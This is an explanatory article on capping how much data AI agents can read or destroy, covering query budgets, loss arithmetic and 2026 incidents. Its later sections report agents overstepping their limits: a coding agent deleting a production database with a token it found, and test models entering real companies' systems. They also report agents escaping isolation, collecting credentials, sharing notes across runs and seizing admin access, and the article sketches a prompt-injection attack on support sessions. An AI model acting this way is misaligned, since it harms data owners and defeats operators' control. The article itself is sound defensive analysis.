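This comparison is a little unfair to the simple counters. In the original order, 84 of the 100 queries added nothing new, so 70% of the rows easily covered all the facts. Wu calculates that a tighter cap of 66 rows would have stopped the original series at the same point as FactGate, with 12 facts used. But if the queries that reveal something new came first, the same cap would let all 18 facts through. A row cap has to allow for an honest agent's repeated queries, and a thief can use that allowance to take new data.

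### What agents did when refused

In a small pilot of 36 runs, Wu gave two Claude models access to the ten-row table. Half the runs used row-level security alone, and half used FactGate with a limit of 10 values, 18 facts and 12 questions. The runs were also split evenly between an honest task and an attempt to find a secret. Wu didn't report results separately for the two models.

For the honest task, the agent had to list a department's receipts of at least 1,000 and count all its receipts. Under both systems, it first counted the rows and then asked for the complete list. Row-level security returned the list, including receipts that the task did not need. FactGate refused the request in all nine runs because the list contained too many values. The agent then asked only for receipts of at least 1,000 and finished the task. All 18 runs gave the right answer, in a median of five steps under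 either system, so the budget reduced the data the agent took without making it fail.

In the other task, the agent had to find the department's largest amount, 1,910, but could only ask how many receipts met a condition. It repeatedly halved the range that could contain the amount, as the manager could with Dev's salary. With row-level security alone, it reached a range with a median width of 0.4 after 19 or 20 queries. Under FactGate, it got six answers. The first count used one of the 12 questions in its budget, and each of the next five used two, one for a new condition and one for a new query. The one remaining question wasn't enough for another query. Seven of the nine runs ended with a range 625 wide, and the other two with ranges of 6,250 and 10,000.

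The agents in this pilot responded to refusals by rewriting their queries, which is more encouraging than what Jha and colleagues saw when web pages and files were unavailable. But the pilot's agents could only write queries and give a final answer. They had no backup to search and nobody to email, so the pilot can't show whether an agent with more tools would try to get around an exhausted budget.

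### How large should the budgets be?

The questions budget limits the halving attack because each threshold the agent tests uses two questions. A budget of 12 allows at most six tests. The default of 128 allows 64, which is enough for a 64-bit key, so a company that wants to protect a single number needs a much lower budget.

A legitimate task may not fit a low budget. Wu wrote a series of 28 reporting queries and set the budgets from a description of the data, before seeing how many facts the queries would use. FactGate rejected five queries because the task's permissions or the query language did not allow them. The other 23 needed 1,476,433 facts in total, less than 2% over the budget of 1,450,000, so FactGate refused one of them.

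Wu then simulated larger and smaller budgets at eight settings. Doubling the budgets let all 23 honest queries through, but in the simulated attack on the expense table it also gave the attacker enough questions to find the secret number exactly. None of the eight settings both allowed all the honest work and protected the secret. The simulations used only one series of queries and one secret, so the results are weak evidence about other jobs, and the old question of how much to give each user remains open. Having the agent ask a person for more when the budget runs out is probably safer than starting with twice as much.

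### Sub-agents and a shared total

If an agent starts ten sub-agents under FactGate, they all draw on the original task's budgets. A sub-agent's permissions and ceilings can be tighter than its parent's but not looser. If one sub-agent has already received a value, another can get it without using more of the budget for values. Once the group's total exceeds a sub-agent's ceiling, that sub-agent can repeat earlier queries but can't get anything new.

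To check the shared total, Wu ran 718 random sets of results through 24 task trees with up to six tasks each, some at the same time. The total matched a separately kept count after every step, and FactGate refused 465 results and never exceeded a ceiling.

One shared total can also become a bottleneck. On a laptop, FactGate processed about 29 new queries a second for one task, enough for around 116 agents each sending one query every four seconds. When 50 queries arrived at once, about one in eight failed because too many were trying to update the total. FactGate added nothing to the total for the failed queries. In a follow-up test, all of the failed queries succeeded after being resent up to three times.

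A more serious restriction for agents is that the prototype requires a person to approve every sub-task, so an agent can't divide up its work on its own. The approvals limit the size of the task tree, but they also remove much of the speed that makes sub-agents useful.

### The price of exact counting

FactGate can only count facts in queries it supports. After finalizing the query language, Wu had a Claude model write one query for each of 40 new reporting questions. FactGate accepted 22 of them, or 55%. Among other things, it rejected conditions joined by "or", certain calculations and some ways of writing dates. Wu did not run the accepted queries or check whether they answered the questions.

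Part of the problem was that the data description given to the model listed some functions FactGate did not support. In a later test with 120 queries per version, correcting the description raised the number accepted from 58 to 67. An agent could also rewrite a rejected query, but Wu did not test how often that would work. FactGate accepted none of the 22 complex business queries in TPC-H, a standard query set.

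The accepted queries in Wu's main tests took 21.8 to 144 times as long as the same queries sent straight to the database. The highest ratio sounds worse than it is:

| Query | Direct | Through FactGate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 rows, 16 columns | 0.9 ms | 130 ms |
| 5,000 rows, 2 columns | 2.9 ms | 101 ms |
| 3 rows of totals, from 1.2 million facts | 30 ms | 2.5 s |
| 100,000 rows, 16 columns | 174 ms | 3.8 s |

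An extra tenth of a second would barely slow an agent that sends a query every four seconds. The delays of several seconds are a bigger problem when a person is waiting, and Wu considers them suitable mainly for background work.

Most of the time FactGate adds to large queries goes into working out which facts the answer is based on. It also needs about 620 bytes of storage for each fact it can count, so a billion facts would take roughly 620 GB. Wu recommends it for tables of 100,000 to a million rows.

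The frozen copy also rules out jobs that need current data. A support agent needs to know where Nadia's parcel is now, and yesterday's copy may not show that. An agent that writes a monthly report can wait for the next copy.

### What the budgets leave open

FactGate limits what it releases but not what someone can work out from it, as the two salary totals for Leeds show. Under its rules, the total for all five employees uses 1 value, 15 facts and 2 questions. The total without the driver adds only 1 value, 4 facts and 2 questions, and subtracting it from the first total reveals Dev's salary. FactGate had already counted that salary as a fact used when the manager asked for the first total. A budget below 15 facts would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the ordinary total for Leeds.

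The budget for facts used also doesn't count records that a condition excludes. If the manager asks how many drivers in Leeds earn at least 30,000 and gets zero, the answer reveals something about Dev, but FactGate counts no facts as used. Only the questions budget limits how often the manager can ask such questions. Wu doesn't guarantee protection against these inferences, and suggests combining FactGate with other protection, such as differential privacy, where they matter.

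A refusal can leak information too, because the agent learns that the new facts would not have fit within the download limit. FactGate therefore caps the number of attempts, at 128 by default. But every sub-task has its own allowance of attempts, so ten tasks in one tree can receive up to 1,280 refusals in total. Successful answers also include the number of new facts counted against the download limit, from which an agent can learn how far two queries overlap.

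Every newly approved task starts with fresh budgets, even if it has the same user and purpose as the last one. So does a task on the next copy of the data. Two approved tasks can therefore take twice as much data as one, and FactGate relies on the person who approves them to notice the repetition. That may work for a few reports a week. But if the shop automatically approved a task for every customer's email, an attacker could get a fresh set of budgets with each email.

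FactGate also counts every fact as one unit, so a working password uses as much of the budget as the price of a shoe. The prices Salim and colleagues proposed could correct that.

### Simpler ceilings

Some software for agents limits only the size of each answer. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for requests to the systems that store an agent's memory between sessions. A request to read memory returns five entries by default, and the agent can ask for up to 1,000. The program that passes on the requests keeps no record of the session, which makes the format easier to use with different systems but means that nothing tracks the total an agent reads across requests.

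Suppose such a memory held a note on each of Alice's 50,000 accounts. An agent could read them all in fifty requests if each returned a different thousand notes. At one request every four seconds, that would take just over three minutes. A database connector that limits only the number of rows per query also fails to prevent this, because the agent can ask for the next rows.

The memorywire format is stricter about changes than about reading. It rejects a request to delete memories unless it lists the memories or gives a condition for selecting them, and a company can have a person review additions and deletions before they take effect. Reads don't go through this review. Munirathinam acknowledges that the log would show a rapid theft only after it happened, and plans to consider budgets for reading in the next version.

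A cap on the whole task doesn't always require FactGate's methods. The shop's support agent uses a fixed lookup tool that opens one customer's record at a time, so the system doesn't have to work out which facts went into a total. Ordinary software could enforce the five-customer cap by keeping a list of the customer numbers opened during the task and sharing it among any sub-agents.

Wu tested a similarly simple ledger, with one database entry per fact. With a million facts, it took 38 to 75 times as long as FactGate's compressed version to check a new result. With 10,000 facts, it took 0.7 to 2 times as long, and at most about 80 milliseconds. The simple ledger would be fast enough for a support task limited to five customers.

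## How much damage can still be done under a limit?

A support task limited to five customers can still leak five customers' records, and a company may run thousands of such tasks before it notices a problem. Let *N* be the number of records its agents can reach, *r* the most they may read in a day, and *T* the number of days until someone notices a theft and cuts off access. Then

records lost ≤ min(*N*, *r* × *T*).

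A company can't know in advance how many sessions an attacker will hijack, but it knows how many it runs, so it can work out *r* by assuming the attacker hijacks them all.

Lowering a download limit reduces the loss only if the new limit is too low for a thief to copy everything before the theft is noticed. If a theft would go unnoticed for 76 days, as at Equifax, a thief could copy all of a million-record table under any limit above about 13,000 records a day.

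### A shop with a million customers

A hypothetical shop has 1,000,000 customer records and a support agent that handles 2,000 sessions a day. Each session may open at most 20 customers' records. One legitimate session in 1,000 needs more, perhaps because a customer with a common name has forgotten which email address they used. The software then pauses the agent and asks a person.

An attacker who hijacks one session gets at most 20 records, or 0.002% of the table. The bigger danger is text that many sessions read. If an attacker plants instructions in a help article that the agent consults every time, all 2,000 sessions in a day could be hijacked. At 20 records each, the shop would leak up to 40,000 records a day and the whole table in 25 days, without any session exceeding its limit.

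The real loss would probably be smaller, because the agent would ignore the planted text in some sessions. At the success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the agent would follow it in 10 to 170 sessions a day, and the shop would lose 200 to 3,400 records. But those averages include many badly worded attacks, and a real attacker would plant one that had already worked.

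Hijacked sessions might also take some of the same records. If each session picked its 20 customers at random, the thief would have about 63% of the table after 25 days, because a million random picks from a million records would miss any given record about 37% of the time (1/e). A thief who could coordinate the sessions would avoid the overlap.

The shop can also limit how many records all sessions together may open in a day. With a limit of 10,000, the thief needs 100 days instead of 25. If the thief's 500 hijacked sessions used up that limit, the agent would stop serving customers and the shop would notice. To avoid this, the thief would have to leave enough records for honest sessions. If those open 4,000 a day, the thief can take 6,000 and would need about 167 days.

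One drawback is that a vandal could shut down customer support by using up the allowance. To prevent this, the shop could let sessions continue after the allowance runs out, but with access only to the record of the customer they are serving.

It could also apply that rule all the time. If software checks who the customer is and opens only that person's record, a hijacked session exposes one record, and the attacker can't choose whose:

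| Limits in force | Most records lost per day | Time to lose the whole table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000,000 | less than a day |
| 20 per session | 40,000 | 25 days |
| 20 per session, 10,000 per day in total | 10,000 | 100 days |
| Only the customer being served | 2,000 | 500 days |

The last row assumes that every session serves a different customer. If the agent is also restricted to emailing the address on the account, even that one record may never reach the attacker.

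With a ceiling of 20 records, 0.1% of the shop's 2,000 daily sessions would need approval. That is two requests a day, few enough for someone to read properly. If 5% of honest sessions needed more than three records, a ceiling of three would produce 100 requests a day, and the person approving them might soon stop reading closely. Restricting each session to one customer could cause the same problem, since every session that needs a second customer's record would need approval.

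### An agent that reads half the table

Suppose the shop also has an analysis agent, which studies buying habits and reads 500,000 records in a normal session. Its ceiling has to be at least 500,000, which is 25,000 times the support agent's. One hijacked session can then take half the table, and two can take all of it. Adjusting the ceiling doesn't help, because a hijacked session can steal this many records without reading more than a normal session does.

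A normal session might end in a report with only 100 totals, so the shop can limit the output instead, as FactGate does with its budget for returned values. It can also remove names and addresses before the agent sees the data, and let the agent write only to one internal folder. A hijacked session could then no longer send half the customer table to an outsider, but it could still put 100 harmful values in its report, or totals that reveal one person's purchases when one is subtracted from another.

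### How long a theft can run

The shop knows *N* and can set *r*, but it learns *T* only after a theft. It was five days at WorkOS and 76 at Equifax. With the shop's numbers, the most it could lose is:

| Limits in force | Noticed after 1 day | After 5 days | After 76 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per session | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 per session, 10,000 per day in total | 10,000 | 50,000 | 760,000 |
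| Only the customer being served | 2,000 | 10,000 | 152,000 |

Until the thief has copied the whole table, halving the daily limit reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the time it takes to detect the theft. A company with poor monitoring can partly compensate by setting lower limits, which are easier to test in advance.

### Harm from a single record

All of this arithmetic treats records as equally harmful. But some harm takes only one record or one call, so a ceiling that permits any useful work also permits the harm. Other controls have to limit it:

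| Harm | What a ceiling of 20 records counts | Control that limits the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stalker learns a customer's new address | one record | narrower reach: only the verified customer's record |
| An agent leaks a live password | at most one record | keeping credentials where the agent can't read them |
| An agent deletes a database | no records read | approval, delayed deletion and separate backups |
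| An agent enters another company's systems | none of the company's own records | narrower reach: no open route to the internet |

A stalker who wants one address needs only one record out of a million, so a download limit wouldn't stop them. The repeat snooping in the hospital email trial was similarly narrow, and a cap on how many different patients' records someone could open would have allowed nearly all of it.

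Restricting the session to a verified customer's records works better, provided the stalker can't pass the identity check. For jobs that need wider access, the shop could require a person to approve opening certain marked records. But the shop has to know which records to mark, and a customer in hiding may never have told the shop about the danger.

### One password can extend the reach

A leaked password may also give the attacker access to a second system. Suppose one of the 20 permitted records contains the password to a supplier's database of *M* records. The attacker can then reach *N* + *M* records instead of *N*, and the shop's limit doesn't apply to the supplier's data.

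In October 2026 an outside attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the initial exploit, which was fast compared with the detection times at WorkOS or Equifax (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). The attacker still obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000.

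Such settings often contain passwords and keys. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) advises customers of Prisma, a database provider, who had stored their connection strings on Railway. Each string contains a password that lets its holder read and change the whole database. Customers can't limit it to certain tables or make it read-only, and creating a new string doesn't disable the old one. A download limit would count such a string as one item.

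The thieves also took keys to paid AI services and ran up roughly $740,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Because the charges grew with use, a spending cap on each key would have limited the loss. The cap has to be set at the service that accepts the key, since a thief who has the key no longer needs the system that leaked it.

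With a credential as powerful as Prisma's, the safest course is to keep it away from the agent altogether, as in McKerchar's stricter design.

### One deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

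PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that the agent ran into an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. The volume held both the production database and its backups, so a single call deleted both.

The agent's task was limited to staging, but it used a long-lived token, found on a developer's machine, that worked across the account (Railway, 2026). Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company's API made deletions immediately and permanently, while customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds.

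A cap on calls would not have helped, because the agent needed only one call to delete the volume. A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the deletion. An approval step would also have prevented it, if the approver had noticed that the volume belonged to production.

A backup doesn't prevent a deletion but limits what it costs:

work lost ≤ work done since the last backup that the agent could not delete.

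The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. If the company had copied its database every night to an account the token couldn't reach, it would have lost at most a day's bookings.

Railway recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, and Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. The company has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, so these deletions do no lasting damage if someone notices within 48 hours. The delay suits a booking system, because customers complain within minutes when their bookings disappear. It is less useful for old tax records that nobody opens until the end of the year. It also protects nothing if the agent has permission to cancel it.

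Backups don't always save the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work on a finished season. The show could not air, so presumably nobody could restore the work.

Caps do help when an agent deletes data piece by piece. In another case, reported in *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), an agent running Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is nearly 480 files a second, so a cap of 100 deletions per session would have stopped the agent after about a fifth of a second. To work in both cases, a cap would have to measure how much data each call destroys, because one call can delete a single file or a whole volume.

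### Test agents with an open route to the internet

In 2026, several AI developers found that models they were testing for hacking skills had entered real organizations' systems. These incidents show what can happen when an agent can access more than its operators believe. Such tests run with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they can't show how often an ordinary support agent would do this.

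Several of the cases involved Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The models had to break into a simulated company and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the simulated company's name matched a real web domain, and that the test environment mistakenly had internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations. The instructions said there was no internet access, so for much of the time the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

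In the worst of these incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It obtained a security company's credentials that way and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the company was real and stopping.

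Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during Irregular's tests. It guessed passwords at one company and used credentials found in a public repository at the other two (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model stopped when it recognized that the companies were real. It reportedly retrieved no information from their systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

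A download limit on the developers' own databases would not have protected the data, because it belonged to other companies. Blocking internet access would have prevented all of these intrusions, and Semafor reports that Irregular has since blocked it entirely for the models it tests. This makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, and some of them also went beyond what the institute intended. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. They did not say how the agents could use the open internet. Clearer instructions might have helped, but an agent can misread or ignore them. Software that let agents download tools from a short list of sites and blocked all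 other connections would have enforced the boundary.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both, citing the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm for a narrow task. Blocking internet access would have worked under either explanation, which is a good reason to prefer it to a fix that depends on the model's judgement.

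These cases also show how large *T* can be. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted a review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered after coming across transcripts in August that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

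An incident stayed hidden for about seven months even though the developer had a record of it. Irregular says such behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and in logs already full of the simulated attacks that the tests call for. A cap on turns might therefore have prevented many of the incidents, but it would also have cut short the long attacks that these tests are meant to measure.

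### When agents collect credentials

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that began with a more restricted setup, in which agents worked on isolated computers and were not supposed to have internet access. But they could use an internal service for installing software, and that service could connect to the internet. On May 26 an agent got the service to send a request to an outside address. Like Anthropic's incident-response agent, this agent could get another system to do what it could not do itself.

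The agents also left each other notes in the software service, so runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate could share discoveries and divide up the work. A limit on each session would have been a poor defence, because one run could use what another had already found.

On July 10 an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Their owners had exposed them publicly, and all 14 gave both read and write access. A limit of 20 records would have let the agent take all of them. Over the next two days, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and collected more credentials there, including some for databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They obtained a limited amount of private data. By July 19 they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

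The security alert that led OpenAI to the agents' activity also came on July 19, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. A team saw some of the forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who handled a later security incident did not know how much the earlier use mattered. On July 4 the agents sent so many requests that the software service failed. OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet by July 8.

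A cap on requests might have raised an alarm before the service failed. It would have done less to prevent use of the credentials, since using one can take only a few requests. Axios reports that in a separate test, another model found credential-signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator.

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the Hugging Face incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks as they put in more effort. A limit on the effort spent on each task, with an accepted way to report failure, might have stopped some of them before they looked for credentials.

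OpenAI is now isolating its test computers more strictly and restricting their internet access, which reduces what agents can reach. It is also using much more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning, so it can intervene sooner than it did in July.
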